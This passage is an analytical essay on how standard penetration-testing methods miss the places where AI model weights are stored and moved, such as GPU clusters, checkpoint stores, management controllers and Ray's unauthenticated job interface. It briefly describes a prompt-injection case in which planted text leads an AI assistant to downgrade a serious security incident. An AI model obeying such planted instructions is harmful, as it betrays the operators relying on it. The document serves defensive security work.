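# Gaps in Standard Penetration Testing of Machine Learning Training and Serving Infrastructure

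## Penetration tests and the places where model weights can be taken

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's computer systems to find weaknesses and show what an intruder could do with them. The testers, who may be from a specialist firm or the organisation's own staff, usually follow a published method or checklist. At a company that develops artificial intelligence, one of the most valuable things an intruder could reach is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Weights are stored and used on equipment that most organisations do not own, such as clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and the servers that answer users' requests, and a tester who follows a general method may never reach it.

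### Tests, scans, audits and red teams

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) is the standard US government account of penetration testing. It defines penetration testing as security testing in which "assessors mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around the defences of an application, system or network. The organisation and the testers first agree on goals and rules. The testers then gather information about the target and attack it, gathering more whenever an attack exposes something new, and report the results. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses, because small faults on several machines can together give access that no single fault gives.

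A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. A scan is quick, and every organisation should probably run one, but it finds what Scarfone and colleagues call surface vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that exist in isolation, and does not look for ways to combine them. PCI SSC's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024), from the council that sets security rules for payment cards, likens a scan to turning a doorknob to see if it is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock. Suppose a research server accepts connections from the whole office network, a script on that server contains a storage password, and the password opens a folder of trained models. A scanner might rate the open server as a minor problem and miss the password, while a tester who follows the chain would obtain the models.

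In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the organisation has the protections that a control standard requires, mostly by reading policies, configurations and logs and interviewing staff. Audits deserve at least as much weight as tests. Tests tend to be narrow because time is short and testers want to avoid disrupting live systems, and Scarfone and colleagues conclude that tests are less likely than document reviews to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. Such weaknesses include giving the wrong people read access to the folder where a company keeps its models. Testers also need permission from everyone whose systems they touch. The UK government's guidance, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, requires explicit consent from any outside supplier whose software a team wants to include in a test, which matters to a developer that trains its models on rented machines.

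AI red teaming is adversarial testing of a model's behaviour, such as its response to hostile prompts. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident. The system has failed at its job even though nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. Weight theft is nearly the reverse case, because the model can behave normally while somebody copies it.

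AI red teams and conventional red teams, which simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, seem to have little to do with each other. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software. Most commercial test reports stay confidential, so practice may be less divided than the literature. Still, the division is awkward for model weights, because they are an AI asset but most ways of stealing them are ordinary intrusion techniques. *AI security testing*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes much of the free advice on software security, leaves out conventional penetration testing because many other resources already cover it, an assumption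 that may not hold for model weights.

### Why weights are unlike other data

A fragment of a weight file is of little use to a thief, but one complete copy provides the whole model. With customer records, the thief's gain is roughly proportional to the number of records taken, and the company can limit some of the damage by cancelling card numbers and resetting passwords. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and the thief can keep running them on their own machines after the developer has changed every password, without the monitoring and restrictions of the developer's own service.

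A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, compares the reported cost of training two leading models of the time, $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. The prices are old, but the argument depends on the size of the gap between them. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

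Some properties of model weights help the defender. Large models take up terabytes, so a copy takes time to move and leaves traces that a watchful network team can notice. A developer can also keep weights in a few controlled places. A later RAND report contrasts this with algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

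Weights have to be in use to be worth anything. A company can't lock a model that customers are querying in a vault, as it could a backup tape, because many machines must be able to read the file at once. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that "must be decrypted and deployed in order to be used", and the company sees this need for online availability as what distinguishes them from other valuable software assets.

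The same RAND report introduced the systematic threat list and the security levels that later work has adopted. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from stolen credentials and flaws in machine-learning software to bribery and armed break-in. RAND found that the great majority had been used against some digital system, though not necessarily an AI company's. The report also defines five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably stop: amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations of the leading state agencies at SL4, and those agencies' top-priority operations at SL5. Each level has a benchmark set of protections, which RAND offered as guidance and expressly not as a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed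 about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level. Ordinary testing is also limited at the upper levels. Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that commercial penetration testers cannot replicate the techniques of advanced state operations.

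### The life of a weight file

RAND sorted its list by means of attack, but a tester also has to know where to look. The simplest way to find out is to follow one weights file from training to use, a route that Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes in some detail. An exposure point is any system that stores, loads or moves weights, or that holds credentials for such a system. The five main kinds are GPU clusters, stores of saved models, research notebooks, inference servers and model hubs.

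Training runs on the cluster. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that assigns them to machines. A training framework such as PyTorch divides the computation among the machines and passes numbers between them over an internal network. Engineers maintain the machines through the management plane, the controllers and software that power, configure and update them. If the company rents the cluster, some of the cloud provider's staff may also have access. The weights sit in the processors' memory and change with every step. They are normally unencrypted there because the processors compute on plain numbers. Confidential computing, a hardware technique that shields a program's memory even from the machine's administrators, would change that. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not think it was ready for production.

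Distributed training requires operations that send data across a network. Google warns that an attacker who tampered with a model's code could combine these with file operations to steal data from the training machines, including the credentials for model storage. An attacker with access to the cluster may therefore be able to reach much more than the model being trained.

Training runs are long and hardware fails, so the training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it can resume. Google describes checkpoints as generally temporary, with only the most recent one kept. But researchers have reasons to keep older ones, since an earlier checkpoint sometimes performs better than the last and can serve as the starting point for another run. Any checkpoint from late in training is more or less as useful to a thief as the finished model. RAND lists additional,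 less secure copies as a separate attack vector and notes that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

Weights in the checkpoint store are usually encrypted on the disk, which protects them from someone who steals the disk. But the storage system typically decrypts a file for any account that has permission to read it, and those accounts belong to the project's researchers, the storage administrators and the training jobs. An intruder with access to one of these accounts receives unencrypted weights.

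Between training runs, researchers examine the model and test it on new data. Many do this in a research notebook, an interactive web document for writing and running code, usually with Jupyter software. The code runs on a server, commonly with the researcher's permissions. It may load a checkpoint into the server's memory, where the weights are again unencrypted, or only send queries to a model running elsewhere. Even in the second case, the notebook may well contain credentials for the checkpoint store.

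The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should have this kind of access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND addressed the dispute by proposing limits on what people with access can do. Most uses of a model do not require unrestricted reading of the whole file, and a software interface can let researchers work with the weights while making them hard to copy. OpenAI took a related approach to its research systems. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company built a tool that grants researchers only the permissions they need, and only for a limited time.

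When training ends, the team picks a checkpoint and prepares it for use. This generally involves serialization, which means writing the weights and a description of the model's structure into a file format that other programs can read. The file then goes into a model registry, a service that stores and versions trained models before deployment. Release engineers can write to the registry, and automated deployment programs can read from it, often through accounts that belong to no particular person. Encryption works much as it does in the checkpoint store and has the same weakness against anyone with a valid account, so it makes sense to treat checkpoint stores and registries as one kind of exposure point.

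The file passes from the registry to inference servers, which load the weights and answer requests to the model. A popular model runs on many servers at once. Each has to fetch and decrypt the file, and then normally keeps the unencrypted weights in memory for as long as it runs. Operations staff can access these servers. Customers should not be able to, but their requests arrive from the open internet, so the servers holding the weights process input that strangers control. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises. RAND treats this as a separate environment to protect, which makes sense because the developer's administrators no longer control the machines.

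Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers frequently download a pretrained model from a model hub, such as Hugging Face, and build on it. Public weights need no protection from theft, but some formats allow a model file to carry code that runs when somebody opens it, and Google advises developers to treat models as programs. If a researcher opens a malicious file in a notebook or on the cluster, its code runs with the researcher's permissions and may be able to reach the company's unreleased models. Companies also keep private models on hubs, where a stolen access token may be enough to download them.

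Conventional penetration testing can reach all of these systems. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list model registries, inference endpoints and overprivileged service accounts among its proper targets, and they consider its logic correct for all of them: identify the weakness, exercise the attack path, demonstrate the consequence. That seems right, but it doesn't ensure that testers will examine a registry. They have limited time, a scope agreed in advance, and a method that covers certain kinds of system and omits others. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes ongoing penetration testing and red teams that give attention to the weights, and a developer buying such a test has to ask what the testers will actually do.

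The question is whether a tester who faithfully followed a published method would look at the scheduler, the notebook server or the checkpoint store, and would recognise a readable weight file as a serious finding. How well any one company defends its weights is a separate matter. A developer may be safe even if the method overlooks its cluster, because it hired testers who knew to look there anyway.

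## What established testing standards ask for, and what coverage requires

None of the established testing standards defines what it would mean to cover a store of model weights, so comparing them takes a yardstick from outside. The one applied here has four conditions, because a test can fail at four points between the first scan and the final report. A method covers an exposure point if:

1. it leads the tester to list the component as a target;
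2. it supplies a procedure that would reveal the exposure;
3. the result counts as a finding even if no CVE exists for it (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities);
4. the tester follows the result through to whether an intruder could have read the weights.

Suppose training jobs write their checkpoints to a file server whose software is fully up to date, but an administrator once gave every employee account permission to read it. A tester scans the internal network and finds the server. If the tester then only compares software versions with a database of known flaws, the test finds nothing. A better method has the tester check which accounts can read which folders, which reveals the open folder. But the testing firm may grade its findings by the severity scores that come with CVEs. Nobody issues a CVE for one company's mistaken setting, so the folder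 ends up in an appendix of minor observations. Even a firm that grades the finding properly may report that employees can read shared storage without looking at what the folder contains. The developer then learns that it has a permissions problem, but not that anyone with a stolen staff password could have copied its unreleased model.

Applying these conditions takes some judgement. A method doesn't have to name checkpoint stores if its general search would reliably find them. But it does have to give a specific procedure, such as "check which accounts can read each shared folder", rather than just "look for weaknesses". To follow a result through to the weights, a tester only needs to show that an ordinary account has permission to read a complete checkpoint. This is much safer than copying the client's most valuable file to a tester's laptop.

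### Methods for any kind of system

Some of the established documents are technology-neutral. They describe the stages of a test and leave the targets open, so a GPU cluster is as legitimate a target as a mail server. Others list test cases for a particular kind of product and cover only what they name. A neutral method permits a tester to examine the cluster but may not prompt anyone to do so.

Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, describe a problem with choosing a test procedure before seeing the target. If the method leaves out IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems, testers will miss every attack over IPv6 unless they depart from the method. Albrecht and Jensen still think such methods can be useful, because most of the systems that people test resemble one another, so a method's assumptions usually hold.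 That defence is probably right for office networks, which are much alike from one company to the next, but it is weaker for a training cluster, which doesn't much resemble an office network.

SP 800-115, by Scarfone and colleagues, is the clearest example of a neutral method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in September 2008 to replace an older guide to network testing. NIST's catalogue still lists the 2008 edition, and no revision seems to have appeared. The guide divides a penetration test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Reporting runs alongside the other three.

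The unit of testing is the host, a machine with a network address. In the discovery phase, the tester scans a range of addresses and lists the machines that answer and the services running on each. Machines that are switched off or behind an internal firewall may not answer, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest looking for them from another part of the network. A cluster on its own closed network could be missing from the list if nobody tells the testers it exists.

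SP 800-115 assumes the network of an ordinary organisation in 2008, with a firewall around the internal network, a few web, mail and file-transfer servers visible from outside, and modems among the possible ways in. It doesn't discuss machine learning, but much of its guidance still applies. According to the guide, most of the weaknesses that testers exploit fall into eight categories, including misconfigured settings (especially insecure defaults) and incorrect permissions on files and directories. Weaknesses in these two categories don't need a CVE, so a tester following SP 800-115 would have good reason to report the readable checkpoint folder as a vulnerability, since its permissions are incorrect.

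The guide has no procedure for finding that folder in a particular storage system. Testers compare the services on each host with vulnerability databases and with their own knowledge, and Scarfone and colleagues note that the manual part of this comparison can catch new or obscure flaws that automated scanners miss. So the result depends on what the tester knows about schedulers or model registries. This isn't clearly a defect, since Scarfone and colleagues describe the guide as an overview and deliberately don't prescribe which technique to use in which circumstances.

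In an external test, the testers begin outside the firewall with little more than a range of addresses. In an internal test, they act as a trusted insider or an intruder who has already broken in, usually with an ordinary user's access, and try to gain more. The internal test is likely to be more informative for an AI developer, since many legitimate accounts there can read weights. The guide also calls for worst-case scenarios that include malicious administrators. Organisations can also order a covert test, which the IT staff don't know about. It is meant to show how much damage an intruder could do, and the testers don't try to assess every system or find every weakness. A developer that buys one should expect to learn about one or two routes to its weights and should not assume the rest of its systems are secure.

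SP 800-115 covers what testers should do after gaining greater privileges fairly well. They are supposed to determine what kinds of information an intruder could read, change or remove, and to repeat this on several systems. A tester who reached the checkpoint store would therefore look at what was in it. Whether they would recognize the significance of a directory of very large files with unfamiliar extensions depends largely on whether anyone mentioned model weights in the planning phase.

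### Starting from what the company would hate to lose

*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) puts much more weight on that planning. A group of practitioners wrote it, and it was under public discussion by July 2011. Version 1.0 is in circulation, and a promised version 2.0 would grade tests by intensity. The standard has seven sections: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting.

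According to the chapter on *Threat Modeling*, a tester should concentrate on the business assets an attacker would want, "rather than an inventory list of IT elements". The tester gathers documents, interviews staff, identifies primary and secondary assets and the groups that might attack, and matches the groups to the assets. The chapter's example is an application for managing customer relations. Its customer database is a primary asset because it is directly linked to the application in scope. The personnel database is a secondary asset because it is on the same server, so an attacker could reach it through the customer database. By the same reasoning, a tester who starts with an inference server would also consider the registry that supplies its models.

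The assets to consider include trade secrets, research data, source code, algorithms and anything else the organisation regards as key to a product's success. Model weights are not named, but the last category almost certainly covers them. TaoSecurity's *Risk Modeling, not "Threat Modeling"* (2011), a blog post on the draft, objected that a procedure built on business assets is a model of risk and should be called one. The objection is about vocabulary, but the focus on business assets makes PTES more useful than SP 800-115 for finding weights, because the tester starts with what is worth stealing and works back to the machines that hold it.

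This works only if someone at the company tells the tester where those machines are. PTES allows for tests in which the client gives no information and the tester has to build the threat model from public sources. Those sources will show that the company has a valuable model, but seldom where it keeps its checkpoints.

The core standard contains no technical instructions for carrying out a test; those are in a companion guide. The chapter on *Post Exploitation*, which covers what testers do after breaking into a machine, is more concrete. It lists the kinds of server they may find, with what to look for on each, including file shares, databases, directory servers, deployment services, certificate authorities, source-code repositories, virtual machines, messaging and backups. The list describes a large office network of about 2011 well, but it has no entry for a cluster scheduler, a notebook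 server, a model registry or an inference server.

Some exposure points would get a proper examination because they resemble something on the list. Under PTES, testers check the permissions on a file share and search it for source code, backups, installation files and confidential data such as financial spreadsheets. That search would find a checkpoint folder on an ordinary file share. The advice fits newer object storage less well, because object storage keeps each item under a unique identifier instead of in the usual hierarchy of files and directories. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes object storage as the backbone of storage in AI data centres. The standard doesn't extend its file-share advice to object storage, so testers would have to do so by analogy. I expect many would say that most competent testers could do this.

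PTES is strongest at tracing the consequences of a finding. From each area they have reached, testers map every route by which data could leave the organisation, including second- and third-choice routes. They then move data out along those routes, using the methods of the attackers named in the threat model, and see whether the defenders detect or block it. This tests whether an intruder could get the weights out of the organisation, as well as whether they could read them. Testers then score each finding in the report by its risk to that particular organisation, so a folder readable by an intruder can rank high even without a CVE.

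Two details need adapting for a large model. The chapter's example of a typical theft is an encrypted archive sent to a server on the internet, but a successful test with a small archive is little evidence of whether anyone would notice terabytes leaving over several days. For legally regulated data, testers following PTES show only proof of access, such as file permissions or file names, if they would otherwise have to store the data on their own systems. A developer would be wise to apply the same rule to its weights and to test the exit routes with a dummy file about as large as the weights.

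### Counting ways in

The Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), first released in 2000, comes from the Institute for Security and Open Methodologies (ISECOM), a non-profit research body. The current edition is *OSSTMM 3* (2010), and a fourth is in development. The manual covers five channels through which someone might attack: human, physical, wireless, telecommunications and data networks. It assumes no particular architecture, and ISECOM has adapted it to protecting a home.

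Its unit of testing is the interaction. The tester counts what ISECOM calls visibility (places where something in scope can be seen), access (places where an outsider can interact with it directly) and trust (places where it accepts interaction freely from another target). In Albrecht and Jensen's example, a server with three open ports has an access count of three. The tester then weighs these openings against the protections in place and the flaws in those protections to calculate a single score, the rav, where 100 means a perfect balance. Trust fits AI infrastructure rather well. For example, a storage server that accepts any request from any machine in the cluster without a password has a trust relationship with each of them, which the tester has to count.

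OSSTMM is also the most explicit of the general methods on what counts as a finding. ISECOM defines a vulnerability by what a person or process can do, such as gain access to assets or deny access to others. The definition does not depend on a public catalogue. ISECOM also requires a certified test report to show what the testers did and did not test, so a developer reading it would at least learn if the training cluster had not been tested.

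Albrecht and Jensen think security professionals should abandon OSSTMM. They mainly object that security is not a quantity, because whether one system is more secure than another depends on what the system is for and who might attack it. A score that adds up openings replaces that question with an easier one. ISECOM deliberately left risk out because it considers judgements of risk biased and dependent on the environment. The critique is based on a close reading of the manual and doesn't examine the results of tests that use it, so it can't show that such tests miss more than others do.

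The objection is a strong one for model weights. If the score doesn't depend on an asset's value, an open port that leads to an unreleased model counts the same as one that leads to a trivial file, and the scoring gives the tester no reason to find out which it is. However, a tester who doesn't know what a checkpoint is may badly underrate a server full of them, and ISECOM's count of openings avoids that mistake.

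### Lists of test cases

The OWASP Web Security Testing Guide, whose version 4.2 came out in 2020, is the best known of the lists. *Penetration Testing for System Security* (2025), a survey of testing frameworks, describes it as guidance for testing web applications. IBM's *Penetration testing methodologies and standards* says the guide has three parts: a framework for testing during development, a methodology for testing web applications, and advice on reporting. IBM adds that testers also use the methodology for mobile applications, APIs and connected devices.

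The guide treats the application as the unit of testing and assumes that a browser or other program sends requests to a server. Its test cases cover areas such as logins, permissions, sessions and input handling. Much of this applies to AI infrastructure because many of its tools are web applications, including research notebooks and many of the dashboards staff use to manage clusters and models. For these tools, the guide provides an actual procedure, which the neutral methods don't. The flaws it reveals count as findings whether or not they have a CVE, and most flaws in a company's own web applications never get one.

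The guide is limited by its focus on web applications. Letting a stranger run code on the server is a serious flaw in an ordinary web application, but a notebook server exists to run code, so the useful questions are who can reach it and what its stored credentials open. The guide's authentication tests address the first question. The credentials usually open a storage system elsewhere, which a test confined to the web application doesn't reach. The guide is also of little help in testing a scheduler that uses its own network protocol, or the file permissions on a checkpoint store.

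Product checklists are narrower still. Each one lists the secure settings for one product, often one version of it, and an administrator or auditor compares the installed system with the list line by line. NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines for National Checklist Program for IT Products* states that the programme's purpose is to help authoritative sources produce checklists, to collect the checklists in one place and to make them widely available. The current guidelines, Quinn and Heiserman (2026), *National Checklist Program for IT Products*, are the fifth revision of SP 800-70 and replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026. They are intended for people who write and use checklists.

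Whether a public configuration checklist helps an AI developer depends on the products it runs. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm and Kubernetes as common choices for scheduling. Slurm is widespread in clusters modeled on scientific supercomputers, and Kubernetes, which manages packaged programs across many machines, is gaining ground. Ordinary companies also use Kubernetes, and the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that writes configuration benchmarks, has a detailed one for it. A Kubernetes checklist is no use on a Slurm cluster, and a checklist for a general web server won't cover the settings of a notebook or inference server that runs behind it. The developer has to look for a checklist for each product and version, and it won't find a public one for software it wrote itself.

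Checklists have roughly the opposite strengths to the neutral methods. They supply exact procedures, and a wrong setting is a finding by definition. But a tester has to know that a product is installed before using its checklist, and the work ends once the settings have been checked. An auditor could record that a scheduler accepts unauthenticated jobs without investigating what those jobs could read. A test that began with the assets, as PTES does, and then used a checklist for each product found could come much closer to full coverage than either method alone, provided the checklists existed.

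### Schemes that fix the scope

When a penetration test follows the rules of a regulator or an industry, its scope often matters more than its technique. The payment-card council's 2015 guidance on penetration testing covers the systems that handle card data and those that could affect their security. It relies on outside methodologies for technique, and Albrecht and Jensen note that it lists OSSTMM as one of five "industry-accepted methodologies". An AI developer with a well-separated billing system could pass a sound test of this kind every year without a tester ever touching its training cluster or assessing the security of its model weights.

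FedRAMP, the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services, publishes guidance on penetration testing. The 2022 edition lists the attack routes a tester must try, including attacks from one customer's account on another's and from a customer's account on the provider's management systems. Both are highly relevant to models on shared machines. However, the test covers the cloud service offered to the government. If that service is a chatbot, its inference servers are presumably in scope, but the cluster that trained the model may well not be.

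Threat-led schemes base each test on the attackers an institution is likely to face. One such scheme is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank introduced in 2018 for banks and other financial institutions and revised in 2025. A test has preparation, testing and closure phases. Intelligence specialists work out who would attack the institution and how, and a red team then imitates those attackers on live systems without telling the institution's defenders. The test's scope is defined by critical functions, such as settling payments, and includes the people and systems that support them.

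An AI developer that borrowed this approach could make "obtain a copy of the unreleased model" the red team's objective. The team would then have to find the exposure points itself, which is useful because the test wouldn't depend on anyone having listed them. But the people who plan the test choose the objective, and a red team that succeeds by one route has little reason to look for the other four or five. None of these schemes was written with model weights in mind.

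It is uncertain how much the published methods shape real tests. Albrecht and Jensen cite a 2015 survey of 32 penetration testing providers in which ten named OSSTMM as an influence on their own method, six named PTES, and three named SP 800-115. Sixteen mentioned OWASP in general, but only three mentioned its testing guide. The survey is small and more than a decade old, but it suggests that firms tend to write their own methods and borrow from the public ones. If so, a gap in the public methods is evidence, but not proof, of a gap in practice.

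### What control standards add

Companies also follow control standards, which, like test methods, help determine what testers look at. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis published in February, examined where some of the most widely used standards make assumptions about architecture, enforcement points and visibility that do not hold in an AI data centre. The standards it covered include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, its control catalogues SP 800-53 and SP 800-171, its AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices.

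The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis covers one setting, a data centre with a single owner and a single tenant that exists to train frontier models. Its main finding is that the common standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context". The Foundation adds that this doesn't make them wrong, and that many of their controls still apply and are foundational. Among other things, it found that the standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, lack a shared vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and have gaps concerning the internal networks and management planes of clusters. That leaves operators to treat an AI data centre like any other or to improvise their own controls. The Foundation proposes an overlay, a set of additions that adapts an existing standard to a particular kind of system.

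Guo and Tomlinson, at NIST, reach a similar view. Their draft, open for comment from July to September 2026, reports a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centre security. The draft is also about protections, but it divides the data centre into four zones, for computing, data storage, access and management, which a test planner could use as they stand. A planner who worked through them one by one would be unlikely to overlook the storage system or the management plane.

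Neither document examines test methods, so any conclusion about testing is an inference. The inference is fairly strong for the choice of targets, because companies often use a control standard to list their critical assets, and the scope of a test tends to follow that list. If the checkpoint store isn't listed as critical, a company is less likely to pay for a test of it. The inference is weak for test procedures, because several of the gaps are places where defenders have no good way to inspect traffic, which helps a tester just as it helps an intruder. The gap analysis has no bearing on whether an insecure setting without a CVE counts as a finding, since the test methods already cover that, mostly well. The analysis also assumes a single-tenant training setting, which excludes inference servers, so its results can't simply be applied to them.

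The table rates the methods against the four conditions. The entries are judgements about what a tester would do by following each document faithfully, and a tester who knows AI systems could do better with any of them. The weak entries are concentrated in the first two columns, where testers need to know that a component exists and how it fails.

| Method | Leads the tester to the component | Supplies a procedure that reveals the exposure | Counts as a finding without a CVE | Followed through to the weights |
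|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-115 | Partly: any machine in scope that answers a scan | Partly: general checks of settings and permissions | Yes | Mostly: testers establish what an intruder could read |
| PTES | Mostly, if staff say where the key assets are | Partly: file shares and backups, but no machine-learning systems | Yes | Yes, including whether data could leave |
| OSSTMM 3 | Partly: any point of interaction in scope | Partly: counts access and trust, without product detail | Yes | No: the score ignores the value of the asset |
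| OWASP Web Security Testing Guide | Only web interfaces | Yes, for web interfaces | Yes | Rarely: the test ends with the application |
| Payment-card and FedRAMP guidance | Only inside the scheme's boundary | Depends on the method the testers use | Depends on the method the testers use | Only if the weights are inside the boundary |
| TIBER-EU | Yes, if the weights support a critical function | Left to the red team | Yes | Yes, if the weights are an agreed objective |
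| Product checklists | No: the user must already know the product is there | Yes, where a checklist exists | Yes | No |

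## GPU clusters: schedulers, management controllers and internal networks

General testing methods assume an office network, where the connections worth monitoring run between the company's machines and the outside world. In a training cluster, almost all traffic stays inside, because the machines must repeatedly exchange and combine their results before continuing. Guo and Tomlinson describe clusters of up to tens of thousands of processors, with fast links between the processors in each rack and a second high-speed network, such as InfiniBand, between racks. These networks often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory while largely bypassing both operating systems.

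This leaves few places to examine the traffic. In its February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation found that the points where a defender would normally inspect or block a connection "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics", the networks that join the processors. It also found that dividing the network into segments, the usual way to confine an intruder, is less useful there, and that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the volume of traffic. These findings come from comparing standards with a cluster's architecture, not from incidents or tests. But Guo and Tomlinson also expect monitoring to be very hard, and they report that hardware in these centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. Machines that drop out or behave strangely are therefore routine, which probably makes an intruder harder to notice.

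A tester may have trouble listing the machines. Standard scanners look for internet addresses, but InfiniBand has its own addressing, so mapping it takes different tools. Some targets also exist only while a job is running. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Alps, a Swiss public research machine with 10,752 GPUs. Its users submit jobs through the Slurm scheduler and bring their own software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and isolate it from other programs. A user can open a remote login into a running container to debug a program, and a tester who scans when nobody is debugging won't find that login.

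An attacker who steals weights still has to move them out of the cluster, and testers are more familiar with this step. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, which move large datasets between the cluster and outside storage, and note that some high-security centres limit transfer rates. These nodes are an obvious place to try the dummy file suggested earlier. They routinely move terabytes, so an alarm based on volume alone may not distinguish a stolen checkpoint from a transfer of training data.

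### The management plane

Most servers in a cluster contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and works independently of the main operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change the machine's start-up settings, install firmware (software built into hardware components) and control how the machine boots. They cite research that found BMCs leaking credentials, allowing full remote access through insecure interfaces and providing a route into the host machine.

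Someone who controls how a server boots can run their own software on it and use whatever access that server has to the checkpoint store. The software that manages BMCs can normally reach all of them, because operators couldn't maintain thousands of servers by hand. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore describes the management plane as a "blast radius multiplier", meaning that one compromise there can cascade across the cluster. It recommends treating the management plane as Tier-0, the label for systems that control all the others, with isolated networks, hardened access to the BMCs and monitoring where possible.

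A baseboard management controller (BMC) belongs near the top of a tester's list of targets because it gives access to the machines that hold the data. General testing methods treat it as just another host with a login page, and a tester who ranked machines by the data on them would put it near the bottom, since it often stores no files of interest. Working backwards from an asset, as PTES does, would lead a tester to the BMC, but only if the tester knew that the controllers existed and could reach their network.

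The Foundation lists accelerator cards, network cards and switches among the components that run firmware, and a cluster is secure only if all of them can be trusted. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little leverage to demand improvements. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres because firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and tampering can survive a complete reinstallation. They consider such attacks feasible where an attacker has taken over a BMC, or where a provider rents out whole machines. A developer that rents whole machines has to rely on the provider to check the firmware between customers, and its testers would need the provider's consent for a test that might damage the hardware.

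Data can also leak through the processors' own memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if nobody clears this memory properly after a job, the next user of a shared processor may be able to read what is left. That would be only a fragment of a large model, but it could be all of a small model that fits on one processor.

### Software that trusts its network

Much of the software that runs on clusters doesn't authenticate its users. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), a paper on decoy systems for studying attackers, reports that developers of AI serving software often assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. It argues that the resulting exposure is a predictable result of this arrangement rather than simple carelessness.

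The assumption is understandable because a cluster's components exchange messages constantly, and checking a password on each one adds work and little protection if only trusted people can reach the network. But it can fail if an operator connects the cluster to the internet, knowingly or not. It can also fail when the operator has followed every instruction, if an intruder is already inside the company using a researcher's laptop or stolen account. The second case matters more for model weights, because a serious developer is unlikely to leave its main cluster open to the internet for long but is quite likely to lose a laptop or a password at some point.

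Ray, the best-documented example, is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Developers use it to train, adjust and serve models. The company Anyscale maintains it and has named OpenAI, Uber and Amazon among Ray's users. Ray is designed to run whatever code a user submits. According to its *Security* documentation, "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". Ray can run many jobs on one cluster but doesn't try to isolate them from each other, and it has no access controls between the developers who share the cluster. The maintainers advise anyone who needs such separation to run separate clusters.

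When a research group runs all its projects on one Ray cluster, each member has, by design, the same access as every other member. If one project's jobs can read an unreleased model, an attacker who takes over any other member's account can probably read it too.

### A disputed vulnerability

In late 2023, three teams of researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the interface for submitting jobs had no authentication. It was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity because anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run code on the cluster.

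Anyscale rejected the report, arguing in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing authentication was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". It reasoned that anyone who can reach the interface is already inside Ray's security boundary, where Ray lets everyone run code. The company also feared that users would trust a built-in password check too much and neglect to isolate their clusters. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication as an extra layer. Anyscale's argument describes Ray's design accurately, but it doesn't help an operator who never read the documentation. The security firm Oligo found that the industry experts it consulted had not heard of the job interface or the CVE.

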